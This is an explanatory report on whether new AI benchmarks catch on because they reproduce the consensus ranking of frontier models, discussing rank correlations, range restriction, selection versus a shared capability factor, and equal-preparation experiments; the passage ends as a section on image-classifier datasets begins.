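# Do new AI benchmarks get adopted because they confirm the existing ranking of frontier models?

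## What does it mean to say that a benchmark was adopted because it confirms the ranking?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare AI models. GSM8K, for example, is a set of grade-school math word problems. A model writes a short answer to each problem, and a program counts the answer as right if it exactly matches the stored solution. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand in for a phenomenon, which for GSM8K is multi-step mathematical reasoning. Each model gets a score, and the scores determine the models' ranking.

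The order in which a benchmark ranks models tends to matter more than their scores. In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt points out that accuracy figures do not carry over from one dataset to another, even a similar one, while the order of the models often does. Most established benchmarks produce, and most users accept, roughly the same order of frontier models (the most capable models at a given time), which this report calls the consensus ranking. The report examines the suspicion that a new benchmark catches on when it reproduces the consensus ranking and fails to catch on when it does not.

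A benchmark is adopted when people other than its makers use it, above all in developers' model announcements and in public indices that track many models. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the 231 benchmarks that 11 prominent developers highlighted when announcing 139 models in 2025. Of the people who wrote those benchmarks, 43.9% worked in industry and 39.0% in academia, so many of the tests come from the same sector as the models they rank. The consensus ranking also affects research on adoption, because Baack and colleagues chose their 11 developers partly by their standing on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes.

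### Why there is no answer key

Although every GSM8K problem has a right answer, there is no answer key for which model reasons best. Social scientists can check a new test against an older, validated test of the same thing. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) notes that few, if any, AI benchmarks have gone through that kind of validation. The maker of a new benchmark can therefore only compare it with another that may itself be faulty.

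The sociologist Harry Collins described the same circle in physics and called it the experimenters' regress. *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (Franklin, 1999) summarises it as the problem that a correct outcome is one that a good apparatus produces, and a good apparatus is one that produces the correct outcome. In AI, the equivalent is that the best model is the one that a good benchmark ranks first, and a good benchmark is one that ranks the best model first.

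A benchmark on a narrow subject can sometimes be checked against records of real outcomes, which nobody has for "reasoning" or "general ability". In *RehearsalBench*, Siddiqui and Perera (2026) ranked models by how well they forecast the effects of changes in simulated bank call centres. They then had the models forecast 33 real organisational changes whose outcomes were already on record, and compared the two rankings.

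So makers compare new benchmarks with older ones. *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) calls this benchmark agreement testing and describes it as the most common way to validate a new benchmark. Yet only 35.2% of the 445 benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed compared their benchmark with others that measure similar phenomena. Some of the other teams may have made the comparison without reporting it.

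### Putting a number on agreement

A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree, on a scale from -1 to 1. It is 1 when they are identical, around 0 when they are unrelated, and -1 when one is the reverse of the other. Two common versions are Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho. To see how both work, suppose the consensus order of five models is A, B, C, D, E, and a new test ranks them B, A, C, E, D.

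| Model | Consensus rank | Rank on the new test | Difference | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | -1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 4 | -1 | 1 |

Kendall's tau is the number of pairs of models whose order the new test preserves, minus the number it reverses, divided by the total number of pairs. Five models make ten pairs, and the new test reverses two of them (A with B, and D with E), so tau is (8 - 2) / 10 = 0.6.

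Spearman's rho for n models is 1 - 6S / (n(n² - 1)), where S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks. Here n is 5 and S is 4, so rho is 1 - 24/120 = 0.8.

The same two orderings thus give a tau of 0.6 and a rho of 0.8, so a tau from one study should not be compared directly with a rho from another. Labels such as "high agreement" also depend on convention. *Benchmark^2* (2026), a framework for grading benchmarks, takes a benchmark's average tau with others in its field and counts anything above 0.7 as high and 0.4 to 0.7 as moderate, so the tau of 0.6 in this example would be moderate.

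Five models are also very few. They can be ordered in 120 ways, and 14 of those orders have a tau of at least 0.6 with any given ranking, so a benchmark that ranked the models at random would agree this well about 12% of the time. Perlitz and colleagues found that results from small sets of models vary widely depending on which models are chosen, and they recommend using at least ten.

### Three readings of the claim

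The claim that a benchmark was adopted because it confirms the ranking is causal. It implies that the benchmark would have been less likely to be adopted if it had ranked the models differently. People who make the claim may have different processes in mind, and one of these does not make it true.

A benchmark's makers can tune it until it produces the ranking they expect. Suppose a team runs a draft test on models it knows, and a small, old model comes first. The team investigates, finds and drops some badly worded questions, adjusts the scoring and runs the test again. Once the familiar leaders are on top, it stops looking for problems. Every repair may have been justified, but the result is still biased because the team used the ranking to decide when to stop. This is an agreement filter, which is any step that keeps a test or question because it reproduces the consensus ranking, or drops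 it because it does not.

Some methods openly include such a criterion. *EvalBuilder* (2026), which examines whether language models can construct efficient benchmarks, grades those benchmarks partly on whether they preserve the ranking from a reference benchmark. This makes sense if the aim is a cheaper substitute for an existing test, but is more awkward if the aim is to learn something new about the models.

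**Filtering by adopters.** In this case, benchmark makers publish whatever ranking they find, but model developers and the people who run benchmark indexes pass over tests whose rankings look odd to them. The reasons adopters give in public are usually more mundane. Epoch AI, a research group that runs a public index of benchmark results, says it started with GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5 because they were convenient to run, frequently used and not yet saturated. A test is saturated when the top models all score near the maximum, so their scores no longer distinguish them. Epoch AI does not list the models' ranking among its reasons. But if earlier users avoided tests with surprising rankings, choosing frequently used tests could still carry that filtering into the index.

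An extreme version of the claim, that unwelcome results are always ignored, is hard to reconcile with the field's history. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) recounts how a 1987 speech benchmark from DARPA, the US defence research agency, showed that state-of-the-art AI could not beat supposedly "dumb" statistical methods. This upset helped bring on a long slump in interest and funding.

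**Shared ability.** New benchmarks may also confirm the existing ranking without anyone selecting them for it. Pupils who do well in mathematics tend to do well in physics, so a new physics exam will rank a class much as the last mathematics exam did, even if the examiner has never seen the old marks. The same may be true of language models. If a single general capability factor accounts for most of the differences between them, almost any competent test will put them in a similar order. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that one dominant factor of this kind may drive performance across many benchmarks, whatever those benchmarks are meant to measure.

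A new benchmark can agree with the consensus ranking because both reflect the same general ability, even if that agreement played no part in its adoption. A developer might pick a benchmark because it is hard, cheap and well known, and it would still match the consensus. So even a correlation close to 1 between an adopted benchmark and the consensus ranking is not evidence that the benchmark was selected for agreeing. Shared ability and selection can also occur together, because developers may still leave out results that depart from the general pattern.

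### Choosing the measure before or after the result

Tuning by makers is one form of postdictive metric choice, which means choosing a measure after already knowing the order or trend it should show. The alternative is to fix the tasks, scoring and success criteria before seeing any results.

This is hard to spot because each choice looks innocent by itself. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists many of the ways it can happen. Researchers can choose tasks on which the model performs as expected, or compute several metrics, such as accuracy and win rate, and report whichever looks best. They can also present exploratory comparisons as if they had planned them.

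Siddiqui and Perera made some choices before they had their benchmark results and others afterwards, and their study labels which are which. They fixed five criteria for agreement on 29 October 2026, before the benchmark runs. One required rho between the simulated and the real ranking to reach at least 0.6, and it came out at 0.92 across 12 models. On 2 November, when they had the benchmark results, they settled the final set of real changes and added a sixth check, on whether the models had recognised the cases. They also compared their ranking with the leaderboard LMArena, which ordered 60% of model pairs correctly against 89% for their own benchmark. They label this comparison post hoc because their plan allowed it only if LMArena listed every model, and one was missing. A reader can give the 0.92 more weight than the advantage over LMArena, but somewhat less than if they had settled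 the set of real changes before the runs.

A stricter safeguard is to commit to a test on a model that does not exist yet. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes that researchers who use language models as instruments register their analysis, then run it on the first eligible model released afterwards. This is meant to reduce p-hacking, which is adjusting an analysis until it supports the desired conclusion. A benchmark maker could similarly freeze the questions and scoring, then wait for the next few releases. The maker would still expect certain models to win, but could no longer adjust the test to fit that expectation.

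### What each reading predicts

If makers tune a benchmark towards the consensus ranking, it should match that ranking better on the models they had during development than on models they had not seen. *EvalBuilder* suits this kind of check because it reports agreement separately for pairs of visible models and for pairs that include at least one held-out model. The published version of a tuned benchmark should also agree with the consensus more than abandoned drafts and discarded scoring rules do, though outsiders rarely see these.

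Surprising results should also draw more scrutiny than expected ones if benchmarks are adopted because they confirm the ranking. Somebody would find a scoring bug that drops the favourite to sixth place within a day, while a bug of equal size that lifts it by five points might survive for years. Extra checking of odd results can be reasonable, so the better evidence of selection is a lack of checking when results are as expected.

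If adopters choose benchmarks because they confirm the consensus ranking, ignored benchmarks should agree with that ranking less than adopted ones do. This is probably the most useful prediction, because ignored benchmarks are often public. But such a gap would not prove that adopters choose this way, because a benchmark with 50 ambiguous questions will produce a noisy ranking and will also put users off for reasons unrelated to which model came first. A fair comparison would have to match adopted and ignored benchmarks on size, noise and subject.

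If shared ability explains the agreement, tests that weren't selected for agreement should agree as well as the adopted ones. Hardt's essay describes a similar experiment in image recognition, in which researchers built a dataset called ImageNot to be as different as possible from the ImageNet benchmark in everything but size. They trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, and the ranking was the same. That makes the explanation credible, but those models were single-task image classifiers, while language models are each trained on their own undisclosed data.

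For *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) chose 24 language benchmarks on practical grounds, such as having at least 1,000 training examples, without considering whether their rankings agreed. They found that the rankings agreed much better once every model had received the same preparation for each test. But they drew the 24 from a standard package of existing benchmarks, so if adopters had already favored benchmarks that agreed, the sample would still reflect that preference.

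### The coarse order and the order among the leaders

"The ranking" can mean the coarse order, which puts large, recent models above small, old ones, or the order among the top few models. A benchmark can reproduce the coarse order almost perfectly and still order the leaders differently. If a new test of ten models reverses the top three and leaves the other seven in place, only 3 of the 45 pairs change order. Kendall's tau between the old and new rankings is then 0.87 and Spearman's rho is 0.95, but both are -1 among the top three alone.

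Real benchmarks behave in a similar way. Perlitz and colleagues compared dozens of prominent benchmarks, using results up to January 2024, and found that pairs often agreed well across a wide range of models but poorly on the few at the top. The top three models almost never matched from one benchmark to another. Benchmarks also agreed less on sets of models adjacent in rank than on sets drawn at random. Statisticians call this effect range restriction. When cases are close in strength, small errors are enough to reorder them, and the correlation falls. The RehearsalBench study shows the same pattern despite its rho of 0.92. The same five models led both rankings and the same three trailed, but the benchmark's second-place model came fifth on the real changes, where very little separated fourth place from eighth.

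The effect of an agreement filter therefore depends on which order it enforces. Almost any competent test reproduces the coarse order, so enforcing that order would mostly remove broken tests, along with the occasional sound test of an unusual skill. Enforcing the order among the leaders would reject many good benchmarks by chance, and the surviving benchmarks should then agree about the leaders more closely than measurement noise would normally allow. Perlitz and colleagues found weak agreement at the top, which is evidence against such strict enforcement, at least up to early 2024. Their data would fit just as well with a looser habit of trusting a new test as long as some familiar leader comes first.

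## How closely do AI benchmarks agree on which models are best?

Epoch AI publishes rank correlations between the benchmarks in its index. Across 17 benchmarks, the median Spearman's rho is 0.73, so two benchmarks typically rank about three-quarters of model pairs in the same order. The median is only a little higher for benchmarks in the same category (math, coding, reasoning or other) than for benchmarks in different categories, at 0.79 compared with 0.68.

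Those are the page's headline figures. Its method note gives the number of benchmarks as 15 and swaps the two medians, 0.79 and 0.68. Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated*, a shorter version for its newsletter, also gives the number as 15 but matches the headline medians, so the swap is probably a mistake.

Some pairs of benchmarks agree far more closely than the median pair. On Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which covers thousands of models, *BenchScope* (2026) reports a rho of 0.96 between MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions, and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of reasoning puzzles. *Benchmark^2* reports a Kendall's tau of 0.99 between OlympiadBench and OmniMath, two sets of competition mathematics problems.

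How much these numbers mean depends on which models were included. Epoch AI required only five shared models for each pair of benchmarks, and it warns that those models are not a random sample. It also warns about the models' release dates, which span a much wider range on some benchmarks than on others. Results on METR Time Horizons, which measures the length of tasks models can complete, run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any benchmark would rank Claude Opus 4.5 above GPT-2 XL. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, whose rankings could more easily differ between benchmarks.

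Model size has a similar effect. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports an average rank correlation of 0.64 between BBH's subtasks, which falls to 0.48 after subtracting the performance that a model's size would predict. Part of the agreement between benchmarks therefore comes from larger models outscoring smaller ones.

### High correlations between tests of different things

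Two benchmarks can rank models similarly without testing the same skills. *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild* (Wu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) used 32 models to measure the overlap between 89 benchmarks in three ways.

Rank correlations between the models' scores were high for almost all the benchmarks, whatever the subject, and reached about 0.8 for benchmarks from the same family or with the same question format. Model rankings on the history questions in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, were closer to those on MMLU's chemistry questions than to those on another history benchmark. Similarity in the wording of the questions was mostly between 0.1 and 0.4, whether or not the benchmarks shared a category.

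The third measure, which the researchers call a benchmark signature, uses ordinary text of the kind that models train on, such as web pages, books and code. For about 17 million words or word fragments in this text, they recorded the probability each model assigned to the fragment given the text before it. Each benchmark's signature is the set of roughly 30 fragments whose probabilities best predicted the models' scores on that benchmark. Two benchmarks overlap on this measure if the models that assign low probabilities to the fragments in one signature also tend to do so for the other.

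Signatures separated the benchmarks much better than scores did. The average signature overlap was 0.285 between benchmarks with the same function and 0.105 between those with different functions. Mathematics and logic had an overlap of 0.21, while coding overlapped least with the other functions.

Searching 17 million candidates for the 30 that best fit 32 models will produce some matches by luck, which would lower the measured overlaps. Luck can't be the whole explanation, because on BBH the method predicted the scores of models left out of the fitting with an average error of 0.076, compared with 0.181 for guessing the mean. Even so, the low overlaps are harder to interpret than the high score correlations.

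The study is also weak evidence about frontier models. Its models were all small, from versions of GPT-2 up to the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, and most of its benchmarks were subtests of MMLU and BBH. These conditions are close to ideal for producing high correlations, since nearly any test will rank a recent model above GPT-2.

### Why agreement falls when the models are similar

Admissions research encountered this problem long ago. A university admits the applicants with the best exam marks, finds that those marks barely predict which of them do best on the course, and concludes that the exam is useless. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* quotes the psychologist Cyril Burt, who called this reasoning a "time-honoured fallacy". The exam may still have been very good at telling strong applicants from weak ones.

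This is range restriction again, and a short formula gives its size. Suppose that scores on two benchmarks have a correlation of r across all models, and rescale both so that their standard deviation (a measure of spread) is 1. A model's score on the second benchmark is then r times its score on the first, plus unrelated variation with a variance of 1 − r². Now keep only a group of models whose scores on the first benchmark have a standard deviation of u, where u is the narrower spread divided by the full spread. The shared part of the second score shrinks to a variance of r²u², while the unrelated part stays as large as before. The correlation within the group is therefore

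r' = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With r = 0.9 and u = 0.25, r' is about 0.46. The table also shows what happens to a starting correlation of 0.73.

| Spread of the group (u) | Correlation if r = 0.9 | Correlation if r = 0.73 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (all models) | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

The formula assumes a straight-line relationship with equal scatter at every level of ability. It applies to ordinary (Pearson) correlations and is only a rough guide for rank correlations. It also covers only groups selected on one of the two scores, which *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* calls direct range restriction. Still, it shows that two benchmarks can agree closely across all models but weakly among the leaders, even if the tests work no differently at the top.

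### The order among the leaders

The older evidence fits this pattern. In early-2024 data from Perlitz and colleagues, pairs of well-known benchmarks agreed on the order of 68% to 94% of model pairs (tau of 0.36 to 0.87) over 20 randomly chosen models. Agreement was lowest between Chatbot Arena and the Open LLM Leaderboard, which was then an average of academic tests, and highest between Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench, which both test conversation.

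The top three models almost never matched, but agreement was lowest in the middle of the rankings. When Perlitz and colleagues split the models into tiers, the average tau was just under 0.5 in the bottom tier, about 0.3 in the top tier and below 0.2 in the middle. Crowding among models seems to affect agreement more than being at the frontier does.

Newer models show much the same pattern. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) lists two scores for each model in a large panel. These match developers' published scores on SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing real software bugs, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Rho between the two scores is about 0.79 across 18 entries from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, ranging from GPT-4o to Gemini 3.1 Pro (GPT-5.4 is counted twice, at different reasoning settings). It is only about 0.14 among the ten entries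 with the highest SWE-bench Verified scores, compared with about 0.95 among the other eight.

Those ten leaders all scored between 76.2% and 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a spread about an eighth of the full set's. The Pearson correlation over all 18 models is about 0.89, so the formula predicts roughly 0.23 among the ten. Ten models are too few to distinguish 0.23 from 0.14, so range restriction is enough to explain the drop.

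Individual models' ranks still differ widely between benchmarks. Of the 18 models, Claude Opus 4.5 ranks first on SWE-bench Verified and seventh on GPQA Diamond, while Gemini 3 Pro ranks tenth and fourth. Some of this may reflect real specialisation. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a second, weaker pattern in which Claude models do relatively well on agentic tasks (those that take many steps and use tools) and relatively badly on mathematics and vision.

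*Redundancy Principles for MLLMs Benchmarks* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in a larger study of models that handle both images and text. It compared the 50 best and 50 worst models on MMBench, a benchmark divided into separate skills. Most pairs of skills had correlations above 0.6 among the worst 50, and the correlations were noticeably lower among the best 50. The researchers suggest that weak models tend to improve at everything together, while strong models already have the basics and differ on harder tasks. Range restriction would produce a similar drop even if skills were just as closely related among strong models, and comparing the best and worst groups can't distinguish the two explanations. The skill scores also come from a single benchmark, so they share a format and a scoring method.

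Some makers of new tests treat disagreement with existing ones as a selling point. *AgentVQA* (2026), a test of the visual skills that agents need, has a rho of 0.67 with MMMU-Pro (questions about images), 0.59 with GPQA Diamond and 0.44 with ChartQA-Pro (questions about charts). Gemini 3.1 Pro is second on AgentVQA and fifth on GPQA Diamond. *AgentVQA* says these differences confirm that general visual reasoning doesn't reliably predict agentic skill. That may be right, but the comparison used only 150 questions from GPQA Diamond and 250 from each of the other two. If a model gets 90% of 150 questions right, its score has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points, which is enough to change the order of models with similar scores.

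Benchmarks can still rank current models consistently when they test nearly the same skill. The best evidence for this also comes from AgentVQA, whose spatial planning section has a rho of 0.895 with the matching track of SpatialWorld, an interactive test, across 12 shared models.

Other recent figures vary widely. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of six agent benchmarks in which rank correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) tests conversation in European languages. Its ranking has a tau of 0.60 with LMArena, 0.40 with GPQA Diamond and 0.00 with BrowseComp, a test of finding information online, but the comparison used only five models, too few to conclude much from these numbers.

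### How much of the disagreement is noise

Two benchmarks can't reliably agree on the order of models if the differences between the models are too small for either to measure. Yang and Chen (2026, *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*) checked 394 claims on the Open LLM Leaderboard that one model was better than its neighbour in the ranking. For 391 of them, the difference in scores was too small to support the claim statistically.

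Agent benchmarks have another source of noise: the scaffold, which is the software that gives a model tools and turns its output into actions. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimated how reliably 22 agent benchmarks rank models, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means the ranking would stay the same if the tasks or scaffold changed. Reliability was at least 0.935 for fixed combinations of model and scaffold, but ranged from 0.148 to 0.841 for the underlying models. On some benchmarks, then, much of the apparent difference between models came from the scaffolds and tasks used.

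Reliability limits how closely two benchmarks can agree. If their errors are independent, their expected correlation can't exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities, so two agent benchmarks with a reliability of 0.5 each would have an expected correlation of at most 0.5, even if they tested exactly the same ability. Hardy and colleagues calculate that even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise a benchmark's reliability by no more than about 0.10 if the choice of scaffolds stayed the same. They project a larger gain from spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one, which would raise the reliability of rankings across different kinds of agentic task from 0.44 to 0.75.

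Scoring rules can also change how models rank. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, reports that two benchmarks asking models to rate the severity of software vulnerabilities rank the same ten models with a tau of only 0.29. For identifying who was behind an attack, tau is 0.24. Agreement is this low even though a single component accounts for 95% of the variation in scores, which would suggest that the tests agree closely. The audit links the disagreement to differences in how the benchmarks extract and score models' answers.

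Tests of other qualities may agree even less. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) compares eight tests of social bias on nine frontier models and finds an average tau of -0.05, no better than chance. It is still unclear whether the tests are too noisy or measure different kinds of bias. Either way, not every set of tests agrees on rankings the way capability benchmarks do.

Benchmarks agree much more closely on the rough order of models than on the order of the leaders, but the claim that new benchmarks get adopted because they confirm the existing ranking is mainly about the leaders. SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond, both widely used, already rank the top five models differently, so anyone who wanted a new benchmark to confirm that order would first have to choose which ranking to use.

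## Does the agreement come from selection or from a shared ability?

Selection could produce this agreement even if the benchmarks measured nothing. Suppose a team writes draft benchmarks that rank five models completely at random, and publishes a draft only if its tau with the consensus ranking is at least 0.6. Of the 120 possible orders, 14 pass. One is the consensus order itself (a tau of 1), four reverse a single pair (0.8) and nine reverse two pairs (0.6). The average tau of the published benchmarks is therefore

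(1 × 1 + 4 × 0.8 + 9 × 0.6) / 14 = 0.69

Someone who saw only the published benchmarks would find that they agree fairly well with the consensus and with each other, although none of them carries any information about the models. The expected tau between two published benchmarks picked at random is 0.53, compared with 0 for two random drafts. The team would need only about nine drafts for each benchmark it published.

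Comparing more models makes this much harder. With ten models, only 0.8% of random orders reach a tau of 0.6, so the team would need about 120 drafts. It is unlikely to build 120 benchmarks in order to publish one. Trying 120 combinations of scoring rules and question subsets on the same answers might take only an afternoon, but those variants would resemble each other, so they would give the team fewer than 120 independent chances.

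### When selection acts on a real ability

Most benchmarks probably measure general ability to some extent. Suppose the scores on two benchmarks have correlations of a₁ and a₂ with general ability. If whatever else each benchmark measures is unrelated to the other benchmark, their scores have a correlation of a₁ × a₂ with each other.

If a large pool of candidate benchmarks has values of a spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average a is 0.5 and the average correlation between two candidates is 0.5², or 0.25. If adopters keep only the candidates with an a above 0.7, the average a rises to 0.85 and the average correlation to 0.72.

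| Benchmarks | Average correlation with general ability | Average correlation with each other |
|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Kept (above 0.7) | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Dropped (below 0.7) | 0.35 | 0.12 |

The same 0.72 would appear without any selection if every benchmark had a correlation of 0.85 with general ability. A high correlation among adopted benchmarks, such as the median of 0.73 in Epoch AI's index, therefore fits both explanations. Correlations for dropped benchmarks, or for tests that were never subject to this selection, would distinguish the two.

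Selection and shared ability also both contribute to the agreement in this example. The filter nearly triples the average correlation, but it could not do so if the candidate benchmarks measured no common ability.

### The general capability factor

Researchers usually look for a shared ability with principal component analysis, which puts all the benchmarks on a common scale and finds the weighted sum of their scores on which the models differ most. If there is a general capability factor, this sum, called the first component, accounts for most of the variation in scores. With 24 benchmarks and very many models, the first component would account for about 4% of the variation if the benchmarks were unrelated and all of it if they were perfectly correlated.

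The idea of a shared ability comes from psychology. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a single general intelligence to explain this. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the first component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in human tests. For 19 language models on five well-known benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding and science, Krakauer found that it accounted for 90%. An earlier study by Ilić and Gignac, which Krakauer cites, found 66% for 591 models.

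Selection can raise these shares just as it can raise correlations, so a high share doesn't rule out selection. In the example above, the first component would account for about 35% of the variation across 24 typical candidates and about 74% across 24 that passed the filter.

A dominant component also need not reflect a single ability. An old objection to Spearman is that each test may draw on many small abilities, so any two tests overlap and their scores correlate. Krakauer adds that AI models' scores also correlate because the models learn from much of the same web text and developers optimise them for known benchmarks. Mixing old and new models in one sample also inflates the correlations.

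Krakauer reports that the factor has weakened. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among four models released since September 2024. Krakauer links the drop to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, but warns that the samples are too small to confirm this. With only four models, the first component would account for at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random, because four models can differ in at most three independent ways. Two of the four benchmarks, MMLU and GSM8K, were also close to saturation by then, so the remaining variation in their scores was mostly noise.

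### Training on the test task

A model's score depends on its preparation as well as its ability. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) define "training on the test task" as using any knowledge of a test's tasks during training. For example, a developer might add multiple-choice questions to the training data or choose the data mix that gives the best benchmark scores. This is not cheating, as training on the actual test questions would be, and the researchers consider it acceptable or at least unavoidable.

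They studied 56 base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training as assistants. Among models trained with the same amount of computing power, those from after November 2023 scored about 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones. They then fine-tuned every model (trained it a little further) on the same material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The gap between old and new models shrank to about half a point on each benchmark, which was not statistically significant.

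The researchers could also create the gap themselves. Fine-tuning only the older models raised their scores by about 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, similar to the newer models' advantage. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no clear advantage in the usual format, where a model's answer is the option to which it gives the highest probability as a continuation. They had a large advantage when the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice. Memorised answers would not explain this difference, since the questions had not changed.

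The way developers prepare their models can make benchmarks agree or disagree. If one developer prepares its models for mathematics and another for reading comprehension, the rankings will differ even if the models are equally able. But a developer that prepares for every popular benchmark will have models that lead on all of them, which will look just like a general capability factor.

### Giving every model the same preparation

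Zhang and colleagues tested how equal preparation affects model rankings, using a method they call train-before-test. They used 61 models from six families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Pythia, GPT-2 and Yi) and 24 benchmarks covering language understanding, common sense, question answering, science, mathematics and medicine. For each of the 1,464 combinations of model and benchmark, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on that benchmark's training questions, making five passes at each of three learning rates. They then ran the test on the version that did best on a separate set of validation questions.

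The average tau between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76, so two benchmarks ranked about 88% of model pairs in the same order, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. NQ-Open, a set of factual questions without answer options, had been the biggest outlier, and its average tau with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74. The tau between the two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, rose from 0.55 to 0.84. The first component's share of the variation rose from 70% to 86%, and was 93% when the analysis covered only the Qwen models.

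Random rankings that happened to agree can't account for these numbers, because with 61 models, fewer than one random order in a hundred million would reach a tau of 0.52 with a given ranking. The result is also evidence against the idea that benchmarks agree mainly because developers prepare for the same popular tests. If that were the main cause, giving the models equal preparation should have lowered the agreement.

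The ability the models share seems to be closely related to the scale of their training. Among models whose training compute is public, scores on the first component rise with compute. Such an ability could lead different benchmarks to rank models in the same order even if it is nothing like human intelligence.

The study's test on new text is perhaps its most useful part for separating selection from shared ability. Zhang and colleagues collected text from Wikipedia, StackExchange and arXiv that dated from 2025, after all the models were released, and measured how well each model predicted it. They left out the Gemma models, for which their software gave unreliable results. Nobody had adopted these three collections as benchmarks, so they could not have been picked for confirming a ranking. Model rankings on the collections had an average tau of 0.48 with the benchmark rankings before fine-tuning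 and 0.74 after it, almost as high as the benchmarks had with each other. Among base models, even rankings on the new text before fine-tuning had a tau of 0.78 with benchmark rankings after it, compared with only 0.51 among models already trained to follow instructions.

*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) reports a similar result with a different kind of preparation. The researchers gave each model one solved example, then had it practise on the benchmark's questions without the answers, rewarding it for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. This also brought the rankings on GSM8K and MathQA much closer together, though the comparison covers only mathematics. The study also shows that the results of ordinary fine-tuning can depend heavily on the training examples, which changed one model's accuracy on a mathematics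 benchmark by more than 16 points. Some of the disagreement that remains after fine-tuning may therefore come from the choice of training material.

### How far the result reaches

The models in the train-before-test study have between 70 million and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), and much of the agreement depends on this wide range. Zhang and colleagues also calculated the average tau among models of similar size.

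| Model size (billions of parameters) | Average tau as released | Average tau after equal preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 6 to 7 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 7 to 8 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| All 61 models | 0.52 | 0.76 |

Preparing the models equally increases agreement between benchmarks in every group, but agreement is still weak among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For the Yi models, which had similar amounts of training compute, it is only 0.30. This is range restriction again, and it limits what we can conclude from the study about the leading models.

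The choice of benchmarks is also a limitation. Most are older multiple-choice tests. The team chose most of them on practical grounds, but it also filtered for agreement, excluding PAWS-EN, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, because its ranking had a negative tau with those of 23 of the 24 other benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to an unusual prompt in their testing software. They may well be right, but an equally unusual prompt would probably have gone unnoticed in a benchmark that agreed with the rest.

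Leaving out PAWS-EN made little difference to the main finding. If it had been included and had shown no agreement with the other 24 benchmarks after fine-tuning, the average agreement would have been 0.70 instead of 0.76. The larger worry is that all 24 come from a package of established benchmarks, which earlier users may already have filtered.

Finally, fine-tuning shows what a model can achieve after preparation, which Zhang and colleagues call its potential. Developers announce scores for models as released, and those scores agree less across benchmarks. Many commercial developers also make it hard for outsiders to fine-tune their models, so outsiders can't readily repeat the experiment on frontier models.

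### Repeating ImageNet

The best evidence would come from tests whose makers chose the content by a fixed rule and published whatever ranking resulted. If such a test agrees with the consensus ranking, selection for agreement can't be the reason. Researchers have built two well-documented datasets of roughly this kind, both for image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories such as "Irish terrier".

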